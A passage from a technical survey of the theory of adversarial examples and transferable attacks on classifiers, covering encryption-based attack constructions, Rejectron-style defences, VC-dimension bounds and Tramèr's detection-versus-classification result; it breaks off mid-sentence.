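On natural inputs the two descriptions agree, because $c$ decrypts to the bit standing next to it. (This requires a scheme whose decryption never fails. Gluch and colleagues suggest a version of Oded Regev's scheme, which relies on the difficulty of solving linear equations that contain small random errors.)

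A classifier that simply reads the visible bit has zero error on natural inputs. It needs neither training data nor the secret key. The attack on it has three steps:

1. Draw one sample and read $\mathsf{pk}$ from it.
2. Draw two independent random bits, $y$ and $y'$.
3. Send $(\mathsf{pk},\, y',\, \mathsf{Enc}(\mathsf{pk}, y))$.

The correct label is the encrypted bit $y$, and the visible bit $y'$ now carries no information about it.

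| Visible bit | Encrypted bit (correct label) | Probability in nature | Probability under attack | Visible-bit classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | right |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | right |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | wrong |

The classifier's error therefore goes from 0 to 50%.

The attacker can produce the same distribution without encrypting anything, by keeping the ciphertext from its sample and replacing the visible bit with a uniformly random one. Each attack input then differs from a natural input in at most one bit and has the same correct label, so it is also a small perturbation when distance is the number of changed bits.

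### Why efficient defenders fail

Another defender might do better than the visible-bit classifier, so the proof has to cover every defender $B$ of polynomial size. It shows that any successful $B$ could be used to break the encryption.

1. Suppose $B$ labels the attacker's inputs correctly with probability $\tfrac12 + e$.
2. Build a code-breaker $A$ that receives $\mathsf{pk}$ and an encryption $c$ of an unknown random bit $y$.
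3. $A$ tosses a coin for $y'$, runs $B$ on $(\mathsf{pk}, y', c)$ and outputs $B$'s answer.
4. If $B$ asks for labelled samples, $A$ makes them by drawing a bit $y_i$, encrypting it under $\mathsf{pk}$ and giving $B$ the natural input $(\mathsf{pk}, y_i, \mathsf{Enc}(\mathsf{pk}, y_i))$ with the label $y_i$. Anyone who has the public key can do this.
5. $B$ sees exactly what it would see in the real attack, so $A$ guesses $y$ with probability $\tfrac12 + e$. If the scheme is secure, $e$ is negligible.

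The proof that $B$ can't detect the attack is similar. Let $P(a,b)$ be the probability that $B$ flags an input with visible bit $a$ and encrypted bit $b$. On natural inputs $B$ raises its flag at the rate $\tfrac12[P(0,0) + P(1,1)]$. Under attack, the rate is the average of all four probabilities. The difference between the two rates is

$$d = \tfrac14\,\Big|\big[P(0,1) - P(0,0)\big] + \big[P(1,0) - P(1,1)\big]\Big|.$$

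Within each bracket, only the encrypted bit changes. The brackets add up to $4d$ in absolute value, so at least one of them is $2d$ or more in absolute value. If it is the first, a code-breaker can put a visible 0 in front of its ciphertext, run $B$, and tell encryptions of 0 from encryptions of 1 with a difference of at least $2d$. So $d$ is negligible too.

The attacker has a fixed polynomial size but beats defenders of every polynomial size, so it may be much smaller than they are. The equilibrium argument gives only attackers much larger than their opponents.

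With two labels, no attack can force an error above 50% on every defender, because a defender that ignores the input and tosses a coin is right half the time. But an attacker that only needs to fool defenders that are accurate on natural inputs can do better by always sending mismatched bits, $(\mathsf{pk},\, 1-y,\, \mathsf{Enc}(\mathsf{pk}, y))$. The same argument shows that these inputs are undetectable. Suppose a defender has natural error $\epsilon$, so it returns the visible bit on all but an $\epsilon$ fraction of natural inputs. If it returned the visible bit noticeably less often on mismatched inputs, it could be used to detect them. So it also returns the visible bit, which is now the wrong label, on all but about an $\epsilon$ fraction of mismatched inputs.

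A defender that always returns the opposite of the visible bit answers every mismatched input correctly, so mismatched inputs alone don't make a transferable attack. Like the answer-reversing copier in the watermark case, this defender is useless on natural inputs.

Mismatched inputs never occur naturally, so a party with the secret key could separate them perfectly from natural inputs. The survey *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) notes more generally that two random variables can be indistinguishable to efficient tests even if they have no values in common.

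### Adding a ciphertext to any task

The visible-bit task involves no learning, which might suggest that only trivial tasks have such attacks. Gluch and colleagues therefore show how to extend any binary classification task so that it gains one. If the original task has inputs $x$ and labels $h(x)$, the natural inputs of the extended task are $(\mathsf{pk}, x, \mathsf{Enc}(\mathsf{pk}, 0))$. The new labelling is

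$$h'(\mathsf{pk}, x, c) = h(x) \oplus \mathsf{Dec}(\mathsf{sk}, c),$$

where $\oplus$ flips the label if the ciphertext hides a 1 and leaves it alone if it hides a 0. (Inputs with the wrong public key get the label 0.) Natural ciphertexts always hide 0, so natural inputs keep their old labels, and the extended task is learnable exactly when the original is. The attacker takes a natural input and replaces its ciphertext with $\mathsf{Enc}(\mathsf{pk}, b)$ for a random bit $b$.

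Suppose a task has a secret cut-off $k$, and a number $x$ has the label 1 if $x \ge k$. If $k = 500$, then 700 has the label 1, but its label changes to 0 when it appears next to an encryption of 1. Even a defender that has learned the cut-off perfectly cannot tell which label is correct, because it receives only 700 and a ciphertext that looks like every other ciphertext.

The defender's answer is a guess at $h(x) \oplus b$, so to get a guess at $b$ the code-breaker needs $h(x)$, which may be hard to compute. Suppose $B$ is right with probability $\tfrac12 + e$ on average over all tasks and inputs. Then $B$ is right at least that often on some labelling $h^*$ and input $x^*$. The code-breaker can have $x^*$ and the single bit $h^*(x^*)$ built in. When it receives a ciphertext $c$, it outputs $B(\mathsf{pk}, x^*, c) \oplus h^*(x^*)$, which equals the hidden bit with probability at least $\tfrac12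 + e$. Only the ciphertexts in the samples that $B$ may request depend on the keys, so the code-breaker can have the rest of each sample built in and encrypt the zeros itself.

For undetectability, we fix $x^*$ in the same way. A natural ciphertext always encrypts 0, while the attacker's encrypts 0 half the time and 1 otherwise. If $B$'s flag rates on the two differ by $d$, then its flag rates on encryptions of 1 and of 0 differ by $2d$. Again, $d$ must be negligible.

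The attack never changes $x$, so nothing about the original task protects the extended one, even if the original task had a defence.

### Points near a line on a circle

An earlier construction, by Głuch and colleagues, uses fully homomorphic encryption, which allows a party to compute on data it can't read. The task is to classify $2^n$ evenly spaced points on a circle, and a secret line through the centre separates the two labels. Half of the natural inputs are uniformly random points, unencrypted, each with its label. The other half are encryptions of such points, with encrypted labels. A defender can learn the line from the unencrypted samples, run the resulting classifier on an encrypted point without decrypting it, and return the encrypted answer.

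The attack uses the fact that any learned line is slightly off:

1. Draw $900/\epsilon$ samples and fit a line to the clear ones.
2. Pick random points from the short arcs where the fitted line crosses the circle, and encrypt them.
3. Send a batch of $16/\epsilon$ inputs, about half of them these encrypted points and the rest uniformly random points in the clear.

The unencrypted inputs in the batch have the natural distribution, and encryption hides that the others are bunched around the line. Głuch and colleagues note that the construction needs both kinds of input. If every sample were encrypted, the attacker could classify points but wouldn't know where the line was, so it couldn't pick difficult ones. The defender would notice the bunching if none were encrypted.

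A defender with $K$ samples can't expect to place the line much more precisely than to within $1/K$ of the circle, because the nearest samples are typically about that far from the line. A defender of size $1/(100\epsilon^2)$ reads fewer than $1/(100\epsilon^2)$ samples, so its error over the whole circle is usually at least of order $\epsilon^2$. The errors are concentrated in the arcs, which make up about $4\epsilon$ of the circle, so the error rate there is at least of order $\epsilon^2/\epsilon = \epsilon$. With the constants in the proof, it is more than $10\epsilon$ in the arcs around the true line and at least $7\epsilon$ in those around the attacker's fitted line. Over the whole batch, including the clear points, the error rate exceeds $2\epsilon$ with probability at least 9/10.

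One lemma in this proof has the wrong constants. It states that a learner with $K$ samples reaches an error of $1/(2K)$ or less with probability at most 3%, but a learner that places the line midway between the nearest samples on either side does so about 63% of the time. The proof reaches its contradiction only if the defender uses at most about $1/(2000\epsilon^2)$ samples. The stated circuit sizes still hold if they include the gates that read the samples. Each sample contains a public key and is far longer than 20 bits, so a circuit of size $1/(100\epsilon^2)$ reads fewer samples than this limit.

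An error rate of $2\epsilon$ in a batch of $16/\epsilon$ inputs means 32 wrong answers, however small $\epsilon$ is. If $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, the guarantee is only that there will be more than 32 mistakes in 1.6 billion inputs. The public-key attack, by contrast, forces a mistake on every second input.

Głuch and colleagues stress that their attacker needs fewer resources than the defenders it beats. Informally, they give its size as about $1/\epsilon$, against about $1/\epsilon^2$ for the defenders. In the formal theorem the attacker has size $10^3/\epsilon^{1.3}$ and the defenders have size up to $1/(100\epsilon^2)$, so the attacker is smaller only when

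$$\frac{10^3}{\epsilon^{1.3}} < \frac{1}{100\,\epsilon^2} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \epsilon^{0.7} < 10^{-5} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \epsilon < 7.2 \times 10^{-8}.$$

| Error $\epsilon$ | Attacker | Largest defender | Attacker compared with defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-4}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{8}$ | $10^{6}$ | about 160 times larger |
| $10^{-6}$ | $6.3 \times 10^{10}$ | $10^{10}$ | about 6 times larger |
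| $10^{-8}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{13}$ | $10^{14}$ | about 4 times smaller |
| $10^{-10}$ | $10^{16}$ | $10^{18}$ | 100 times smaller |

The theorem requires $1/\epsilon$ to exceed a large polynomial in the security parameter, so the claim holds in the limit. But it doesn't apply even to a classifier that is wrong on one in ten million inputs.

Głuch and colleagues acknowledge that the circle task also differs from the tasks in the three-way theorem. Encryption is randomised, so an encrypted point has many correct answers, since any ciphertext that decrypts to the right label counts. The circle task therefore doesn't strictly show that the theorem's attack case occurs for a classification task, but the public-key task does.

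The public-key task also needs a weaker assumption. Fully homomorphic encryption implies collision-resistant hashing, which compresses data so that nobody can efficiently find two inputs with the same output. Earlier results show that one can't build such hashing from public-key encryption in a "black-box" way, using the encryption scheme only as a subroutine. Gluch and colleagues conclude that one can't build fully homomorphic encryption from public-key encryption that way either.

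### Does every attack need cryptography?

All three constructions use encryption, and Głuch and colleagues prove that this is partly unavoidable. Any task with a transferable attack gives an EFID pair, meaning two distributions that are efficiently samplable, statistically far apart and computationally indistinguishable. The measure of "far" is total variation distance,

$$\Delta(\mathcal{D}^0, \mathcal{D}^1) = \tfrac12 \sum_x \big|\mathcal{D}^0(x) - \mathcal{D}^1(x)\big|,$$

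which is the largest difference in flag rates that any test can achieve, however large the test. In the public-key task, the distance between one natural input and one attack input is 1/2, because half of the attack inputs are mismatched. For $q$ independent inputs it is $1 - 2^{-q}$.

Suppose an attacker of size $S_A$ beats every defender of size up to $S_B$, where $S_B \ge S_A$. Suppose also that a learner of size $S_A$ reaches error $\epsilon$ with probability $p$. Let $\mathcal{D}^0$ be a batch of $q$ natural inputs and $\mathcal{D}^1$ a batch from the attacker.

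- Both are efficiently samplable, since the example oracle supplies natural inputs and the attacker's circuit produces the rest.
- They are computationally indistinguishable, because that is part of the definition of the attack.
- To see that they are far apart, consider a test that trains a model $f$, compares its answers on the batch with the correct labels, and reports an attack if more than a $2\epsilon$ fraction are wrong. On a natural batch, it gives a false alarm with probability at most $1 - p + e^{-\epsilon q/3}$, where the last term covers unlucky batches. On the attacker's batch, it reports an attack with at least the probability $c$ that the definition guarantees, because training $f$ and answering with it is one of the strategies available to a defender.

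Subtracting gives

$$\Delta(\mathcal{D}^0, \mathcal{D}^1) \ge p + c - 1 - e^{-\epsilon q/3}.$$

Głuch and colleagues state half of this, which is weaker than their argument allows. For the circle task, $p$ and $c$ are both 9/10 and $q = 16/\epsilon$, so the distance is at least 0.79. The test doesn't contradict undetectability, because it uses the correct labels of the attacker's inputs, which an efficient defender may be unable to compute. In the public-key task, finding those labels means decrypting.

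The condition $S_B \ge S_A$ matters because far-apart pairs exist without cryptography if the samplers may be larger than the distinguishers. The earlier toy example of random strings and strings with an even number of ones is such a pair for circuits with fewer than $n$ gates. The two distributions are at distance 1/2, and a circuit of a few times $n$ gates can sample either. The attack from the equilibrium argument is also larger than the defenders it beats, so its existence alone is not evidence of cryptographic hardness.

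In the standard setting, security must hold against every polynomial-time test. The survey *Mathematical foundations of modern cryptography* states that, in this setting, EFID pairs exist exactly when one-way functions do, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert. Głuch and colleagues cite Oded Goldreich's 1990 proof that EFID pairs also exist exactly when pseudorandom generators do. These generators stretch a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can tell from a uniformly random one. These equivalences do not by themselves show that every transferable attack yields a pseudorandom generator.

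Głuch and colleagues don't claim this, because their samplers use the example oracle. The standard construction treats a sampler as a function from coin tosses to outputs and builds the generator from that function, using the coin tosses as part of the seed. When a sampler gets an input from the oracle, some of the randomness comes from nature, and there may be no efficient function that imitates it. For photographs of animals, the oracle is in effect a camera, which a seed can't replace.

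The fixed size bounds are a second obstacle, because a pair that is secure only against circuits of size $S_B$ may lose that security in a construction that enlarges the circuits involved. Neither obstacle arises in the public-key task, where anyone with the public key can sample both distributions and security holds against circuits of every polynomial size, but the hardness of that task is assumed from the start.

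### Are these tasks too artificial?

The most obvious objection is that the defender fails only because of how the task's designers chose to label inputs that never occur naturally. In the public-key task, the correct label of an attack input depends on a secret key that no defender has. If the label were simply the visible bit, every natural input would keep its label and the training samples would be unchanged, but the visible-bit classifier would be right on every possible input and the attack would fail. The extended tasks have the same weakness. By contrast, when a network misclassifies a panda as a gibbon, anyone who looks at the picture can see the mistake.

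The choice of labels does have some justification. The attacker can start from a natural input with label $y$ and change only the visible bit, and under the bounded-perturbation model a change that small should not alter the label. On this reading, the ciphertext is the real content and the visible bit is a superficial cue that always agrees with it in natural data. Gluch and colleagues cite a 2019 hypothesis by Ilyas and colleagues that adversarial examples exist because models use features that predict the label very well but are not robust. The visible bit is an extreme case, since it predicts the natural label perfectly and the robust alternative, the ciphertext, is unreadable.

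Głuch and colleagues present the circle task as proof that transferable attacks are a necessary third option beside watermarks and defences, and Gluch and colleagues later describe that result as showing that the attack case "cannot be removed in general". If the attack-or-defence theorem held without the attack case, every learnable classification task would have a defence, so a single counterexample, even an artificial one, shows that the case is needed. The public-key task is such a counterexample, because a published model together with its flagging rule is a defender of polynomial size, and it errs on half of the attacker's inputs while flagging them no more often than natural ones.

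Transferable attacks do not require secret-key labels either. In the circle task, a larger defender could draw more samples, locate the line more precisely and answer the attacker's encrypted points correctly without decrypting them. The smaller defenders fail because they have too little data. However, the attack guarantees only a tiny error rate, and Gluch and colleagues give no classification task that combines a high error rate with labels that a somewhat larger defender could compute.

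## Which tasks provably have a defence, even against unlimited attackers?

In tasks simpler than the public-key task, a modest number of labelled samples determines the label of almost every input, and the defender can work out which inputs remain uncertain. If the defender flags those, extra computing power doesn't help the attacker, because the model can make mistakes only on flagged inputs. The public-key task has no defence because its labels depend on a key that no efficient defender can find.

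### VC dimension

The number of samples this takes depends on how flexible the set of possible labellings is. The standard measure of this flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class of labellings shatters a set of points if its labellings produce every possible combination of labels on those points. The VC dimension $d$ is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

A cut-off labelling gives $x$ the label 1 if $x \ge k$ and 0 otherwise. A single number can get either label, depending on $k$, so the class of these labellings shatters it. But for two numbers $a < b$, no cut-off gives $a$ the label 1 and $b$ the label 0, so the VC dimension is 1. Intervals, which label the numbers inside them 1 and all others 0, have VC dimension 2. They can shatter two numbers but not three, because any interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one.

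A class with a low VC dimension can label a large set of points in relatively few ways. For example, cut-offs can label $m$ numbers in only $m+1$ of the $2^m$ possible ways. For any class of VC dimension $d$, Sauer's lemma bounds the number of ways by roughly $m^d$. So on the order of $(d\log(1/\epsilon) + \log(1/\delta))/\epsilon$ samples are enough to ensure, with probability at least $1-\delta$, that every labelling in the class that fits them has error at most $\epsilon$.

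### A defence for cut-offs

Gluch and colleagues turn this into a defence:

1. Draw labelled samples and keep them.
2. Publish a model $f$ from the class that fits all of them.
3. When an input $x$ arrives, look for a labelling that fits the samples and gives $x$ a 0, and for one that fits them and gives $x$ a 1. If both exist, flag $x$.

Suppose the inputs are the integers from 0 to 1023 and the secret cut-off is 400. The largest sample with label 0 is 396 and the smallest with label 1 is 405, so every cut-off from 397 to 405 fits the samples. The learner sets its cut-off at 397, just above the largest sample with label 0.

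| Input | Correct label | Model's answer | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–396 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 397–399 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 400–404 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 405–1023 | 1 | 1 | no |

The rule flags every input that $f$ labels incorrectly. Both $f$ and the correct labelling $h$ fit the samples, so if they disagree on $x$, both labels are still possible for $x$ and the rule flags it.

The defender also needs to flag few natural inputs. Let $\mu$ be the expected share that it flags.

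1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every cut-off that fits has error at most $\epsilon$, so it lies within $2^n\epsilon$ of the true cut-off $k$.
2. If the rule flags $x$, then two fitting cut-offs $i$ and $j$ satisfy $i \le x < j$. So $k - 2^n\epsilon \le x < k + 2^n\epsilon$.
3. That range contains at most $2 \cdot 2^n\epsilon$ integers, a share of at most $2\epsilon$.
4. In the remaining cases, which have probability at most $\delta$, the rule might flag everything. Therefore $\mu \le 2\epsilon + \delta$.

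For $\epsilon = \delta = 0.01$, the bound is 0.03. In the example, about 500 samples achieve this, and the average share of flagged numbers is then only about 0.3%.

Now let the defender tolerate an error of 0.10, and let $a$ be the probability that $f$ mislabels the attacker's input. If $a < 0.10$, the model is robust enough. If $a \ge 0.10$, the rule flags at least 0.10 of the attacker's inputs on average, compared with at most 0.03 of natural ones, so the attack raises the flag rate by at least 0.07. The argument holds for attackers of any size, even those that know the samples. The guarantee is also stronger than the definition requires, because a defender that declines to answer flagged inputs never gives a wrong answer and declines at most 3% of natural inputs on average.

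### Why some tasks need a batch

The same rule can fail badly for intervals. Suppose the true interval is so short that no sample falls inside it. Every sample has the label 0, but any number not in the sample lies in some tiny interval that contains no samples. The rule therefore flags nearly every natural input, even though the VC dimension is only 2 and a model that always answers 0 is very accurate.

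Without those flags, an attacker who knows the interval can send one number from it again and again. Each copy looks natural by itself, but a batch full of copies does not. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, base their defence on this difference. Their algorithm, Rejectron, receives $n$ labelled training inputs and a batch of $n$ unlabelled test inputs, any of which an attacker may have chosen. It may decline to answer some of them:

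1. Fit a model $h$ to the training data.
2. Among the labellings that agree with $h$ on every training input, find the one that disagrees with $h$ on the most test inputs still accepted.
3. If they disagree on at most a share $\epsilon$ of the batch, stop. Otherwise reject every input on which they disagree, and repeat step 2.

Each repetition removes more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the batch, so there are fewer than $1/\epsilon$ repetitions. When the algorithm stops, $h$'s share of errors on accepted inputs is at most $\epsilon$, because the correct labelling was one of the candidates in step 2.

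Rejectron also rejects few natural inputs, since it never rejects a training input. Consider the natural batch as it was before the attacker changed it. If a rule fixed in advance rejects $r$ inputs from this batch and the training set together, the chance that all $r$ belong to the batch is at most $2^{-r}$. Rejectron picks its rule after seeing the data, but at most $1 + 1/\epsilon$ labellings define the rule, and by Sauer's lemma each has at most about $(2n)^d$ versions on these $2n$ inputs. Adding up over all the possible rules gives a rejection rate of order $d\log n/(\epsilon n)$. Choosing $\epsilon$ to balance errors against rejections keeps both, with probability at least $1-\delta$, below

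$$\epsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n} + \frac1n\log_2\frac1\delta.$$

For intervals, with a million inputs of each kind, $\epsilon^*$ is about 0.9%. The attacker can have unlimited computing power and can see $h$, the training data and the original batch. The bound on rejections covers only natural inputs, so if the attacker replaces the whole batch, Rejectron may reject all of it.

When training and test inputs come from the same distribution, as in ordinary learning, the error is of order $d/n$, much smaller than the square-root bound. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the square root is unavoidable for some classes. For these, with $n$ training inputs and $m$ test inputs, errors and rejections together are at least of order $\sqrt{d/\min(m,n)}$, so a large training set can't make up for a small batch of test inputs.

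A simple relative of Rejectron, which trains a second model to tell training inputs from test inputs, was also tested on handwritten letters. For each of eight letters, the attacker found one image that the classifier got wrong and made 3,000 copies, each with one pixel slightly altered. The method kept both errors and rejections low. SelectiveNet, an existing method that decides what to reject without looking at the test batch, had an error rate of 0.02% on ordinary letters and 76.78% on the set with the copies.

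### From rejections to a general defence

Głuch and colleagues adapt Rejectron to their own game, where the defender publishes a model and flags a batch as a whole. The defender draws $N = d\log^2 d/\epsilon^3$ samples and publishes a model that fits them. It then runs the rest of Rejectron on a batch of $N$ inputs and flags the batch if Rejectron rejects more than $2\epsilon/3$ of it. If the batch is not flagged, the model's errors on rejected inputs make up at most $2\epsilon/3$ of the batch and its errors on accepted inputs at most $\epsilon/2$, so its total error is below $2\epsilon$. Each guarantee holds with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ against attackers of any size.

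The batches are enormous. For $d = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, $N$ is about 110 million, although by the formula for $\epsilon^*$ about 20 million would do. (For $d = 1$ the printed formula gives $N = 0$. Replacing $\log d$ with $\log 2d$ fixes this.)

Stated informally, the result is that every task of polynomial VC dimension has a defence of polynomial size. This needs a further condition, because the public-key task is a counterexample. A class of $M$ labellings has VC dimension at most $\log_2 M$, since shattering $k$ points requires $2^k$ labellings. Each key pair gives one labelling, so the VC dimension of the public-key task is at most the number of bits in the two keys. A defender with unlimited time could search for the secret key and decrypt, but no defence of polynomial size exists if the encryption is secure.

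At the end of their proof, they assume the missing condition, which is that a polynomial-size circuit can perform empirical risk minimisation (ERM), finding the labelling in the class with the fewest errors on given data. For the public-key task, this would amount to breaking the encryption. The assumption matters more than the VC dimension. For example, if circuits of 1,000 gates compute the labellings, the VC dimension is at most about 21,500, however hard the task is to learn. A polynomial VC dimension limits how much data the defender needs, but the defence is efficient only if the defender can also process that data efficiently.

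### Later improvements

Much of the later work therefore concerns computation. Rejectron needs ERM on data with contradictory labels, which is NP-hard even for very simple classes. In *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Kalai and Kanade (2021) replaced ERM with a learner that needs to tolerate only one-sided noise. They also proved that such a learner is necessary, because any algorithm with Rejectron's kind of guarantee yields one. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gave efficient algorithms for several classes when the training inputs follow a known distribution, such as a Gaussian.

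Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) show in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that, without assumptions on the distributions, rejecting a whole test set is no easier than rejecting single inputs. An algorithm that rejects a set of $m$ test inputs has told them apart from training inputs. Replacing training inputs with test inputs one at a time, as in the reduction for two encrypted bits, gives a distinguisher for single inputs with an advantage of order $1/m$. Klivans and colleagues then amplify this advantage until it separates the two kinds of input reliably.

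Their equivalence also means that if one problem is hard, so is the other. Even for halfspaces, which label points by their side of a plane, an efficient algorithm for either would solve a long-standing open problem in learning theory. They avoid this obstacle by letting the learner request labels for inputs of its choice before it sees the test set.

A separate line of work considers inputs that arrive one at a time instead of in a batch. In the model of *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel and Hanneke, 2023), some inputs are natural and others are injected by an attacker. The learner receives the correct label after each round. Wrong answers are always penalised, but abstaining is penalised only if the input was natural. If the learner had to answer every time, an attacker could force endless mistakes even for cut-offs on the real line, by always injecting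 the midpoint of the interval where the cut-off could still lie.

Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, settled how well a learner can do in much of this model. When the learner knows the natural distribution, they measure its remaining uncertainty by

$$\Theta = \sum_{k=0}^{d} \beta^k \rho_k,$$

where $\rho_k$ is the probability that the labellings still possible shatter $k$ fresh natural inputs. The learner works out what $\Theta$ would become under either label, abstains if both values are large, and otherwise picks the label with the larger one. Every mistake then shrinks $\Theta$ by a constant factor. Since $\Theta$ starts below $(1+\beta)^d$ and never drops below 1, there are at most $d\log(1+\beta)/\log(4/3)$ mistakes. With $\beta$ equal to the number of rounds $T$, the learner also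 abstains on at most two natural inputs on average. For cut-offs and a million rounds, this means at most 48 mistakes.

The guarantees are much weaker when the learner doesn't know the distribution. If the attacker fixes its injections in advance, the learner can limit its mistakes over $T$ rounds to order $T^\alpha$ and its abstentions on natural inputs to order $dT^{1-\alpha}$, for any $0 \le \alpha < 1$. Blanchard and colleagues prove that no learner can do better for every class. With $d = 1$ and $\alpha = 1/2$, a million rounds give on the order of 1,000 mistakes and 1,000 abstentions. None of these bounds limits how much computation the learner uses.

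### A watermark on a task that has a defence

Głuch and colleagues also construct a watermark for a task of VC dimension $d$. The inputs are the numbers from 1 to $100d^2$, all equally likely, and exactly $d$ of them have the label 1. The model's owner proceeds as follows:

1. Draw on the order of $d/\epsilon$ samples and collect the inputs with label 1.
2. Pick about $1/\epsilon$ of these at random as the secret inputs.
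3. Change their labels to 0, train $f$ on the altered data and publish it.
4. To test a suspect, toss a coin and send either the secret inputs or a natural batch.

The published model is wrong on every secret input. A copier with $d/100$ gates can read fewer than $d/100$ samples, which almost certainly include none of the secret inputs. To the copier, these inputs look like random numbers, and $f$ outputs 0 on all of them, as it does on nearly every natural input. To pass the test reliably, the copier would have to tell secret inputs from natural ones, so that it could disagree with $f$ on the secret batch and agree with it on the natural ones. Głuch and colleagues show that its chance of passing is at most 56%.

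The same task has a defence against attackers of any size. With on the order of $d^2\log d$ samples, a party will probably see all $100d^2$ numbers and can publish a complete table of their labels, in which no attacker can find an error. This doesn't conflict with the watermark, whose security covers only copiers far too small to build the table.

However, the proof breaks down at uniqueness, the condition that someone who trained from scratch should pass. Głuch and colleagues argue that the secret inputs are random numbers, on which an accurate model rarely errs. But the owner chose them because their label is 1. An independently trained model has seen few of them, if any, and assigns the label 1 to at most $d$ of the $100d^2$ numbers. It therefore answers 0 on nearly all the secret inputs and fails whenever the owner sends the secret batch. If $\epsilon$ is at most of order $1/\sqrt d$,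 a repair satisfies the definition. A trainer with $d/\epsilon$ samples will probably have seen at least one secret input with its label of 1, and can then answer 1 on the whole batch. Someone who simply trains a model and uses it would still fail the test and be wrongly accused.

### Detecting small perturbations

In the cut-off task, the defender detects errors that it can't correct. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, shows that for small perturbations this advantage largely disappears if computation is free. Suppose a detector answers natural inputs correctly, and for every change of size up to $\epsilon$ it either still gives the right label or rejects. Tramèr builds from it a classifier that never rejects and withstands changes of size up to $\epsilon/2$:

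1. Run the detector on the input $\hat x$. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects, search all points within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that point.

Let $x$ be the natural input from which the attacker made $\hat x$. The search always finds a point, because $x$ itself lies within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and the detector accepts it. Any point $x'$ the search finds is at most $\epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon$ from $x$, so the detector's label for $x'$ is correct. The same halving occurs in error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits each bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but correct only one.

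A similar construction turns a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$ into a detector that is robust at $\epsilon$. Both constructions use only the given model and need no further training data.

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors, and found that 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. One detector for small colour images had a claimed accuracy of 75% against perturbations of size 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at size 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Tramèr attributes these claims mainly to testing most of the detectors only against fixed attacks, which were not designed to evade them. An inefficient classifier that robust might exist, but nobody knew how to use extra computation to get one. Stronger attacks later broke many of the detectors.

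The theorem doesn't carry over to games between parties of bounded size, because the search in step 2 may take exponential time. An efficient detector therefore yields only an inefficient classifier, and such a classifier can exist even when every efficient defender fails, as in the public-key task. Tramèr likewise notes that his reduction can't show that detection is hard in earlier results where robust classification is possible but computationally hard.

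The proof also requires a measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and a natural input close to $\hat x$ with the same correct label. An attacker who can send anything doesn't have to start from a natural input, so there may be no such input nearby. In the cut-off example, 399 and 400 have different correct labels, and the defender flags both. Searching the accepted numbers nearby can't reveal where the cut-off lies between 397 and 405.

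## Does computational hardness help the attacker or the defender when perturbations are small?

Tramèr's theorem assumes unlimited computing power. When computing power is limited, a robust classifier may be too hard for the defender to find, or a harmful perturbation too hard for the attacker to find. Theorists have built tasks for both cases. In most of these tasks, the size of a perturbation is its Hamming distance, the number of coordinates it changes.

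### Enough data, too much computation

*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) listed four possible reasons why every known classifier had adversarial examples: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one is computationally intractable even with enough data, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. The first seems unlikely for images, which people classify fairly robustly.

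Their evidence against the second is a short argument. Suppose that, whichever version of the task is drawn, some classifier in a finite set $F$ errs on at most a share $\delta$ of the inputs even after the worst allowed perturbation. A learner with unlimited time can pick the member of $F$ that does best on its samples under such perturbations. A bad classifier will probably do badly on the samples too, and a union bound over $F$ shows that

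$$n = O\!\left(\frac{\delta+\delta'}{\delta'^2}\,\log|F|\right)$$

samples are enough to reach an error of $\delta + \delta'$. For $2^d$ classifiers, this number grows only in proportion to $d$. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in terms of VC dimension: in the worst case, robust learning needs no more samples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor.

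Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn constructed a task that is easy to learn in the ordinary sense but computationally hard to learn robustly for any statistical-query algorithm. Such an algorithm has access only to approximate averages of functions it chooses over the data, which is enough to run gradient descent and most other standard methods. In their task, the data look like a Gaussian except in a hidden subspace, where the two classes are far apart but have many of the same averages as a Gaussian. Robust learning takes exponentially many queries, even with exponentially precise answers. The proof doesn't rule out efficient robust learning by other kinds of algorithms.

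### A generator with a trapdoor

*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) removed this restriction by making a cryptographic assumption. It used the Blum–Blum–Shub generator, which works modulo $N = pq$, where $p$ and $q$ are secret primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. In its simplest form, the generator starts from a random square $x_0$ modulo $N$ and repeatedly computes $x_{i+1} = x_i^2 \bmod N$. It outputs the parities of $x_1, \dots, x_{m-1}$ and then the whole of $x_m$.

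For example, let $N = 7 \times 11 = 77$, $x_0 = 4$ and $m = 3$. The sequence continues 16, 25, 9, so the output is 0, 1 and then 9. Anyone who knows the factors can work backwards from 9 to 25 to 16 and check that the parities match, because every square that shares no factor with $N$ has exactly one square root that is itself a square. A long random string would almost never pass this check. Without the factors, the output looks random to every efficient test if the quadratic residuosity assumption holds. This assumption states that, without the factors, no efficient algorithm can distinguish squares modulo $N$ from the non-squares that a well-known quick test misses.

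The classification task is then as follows:

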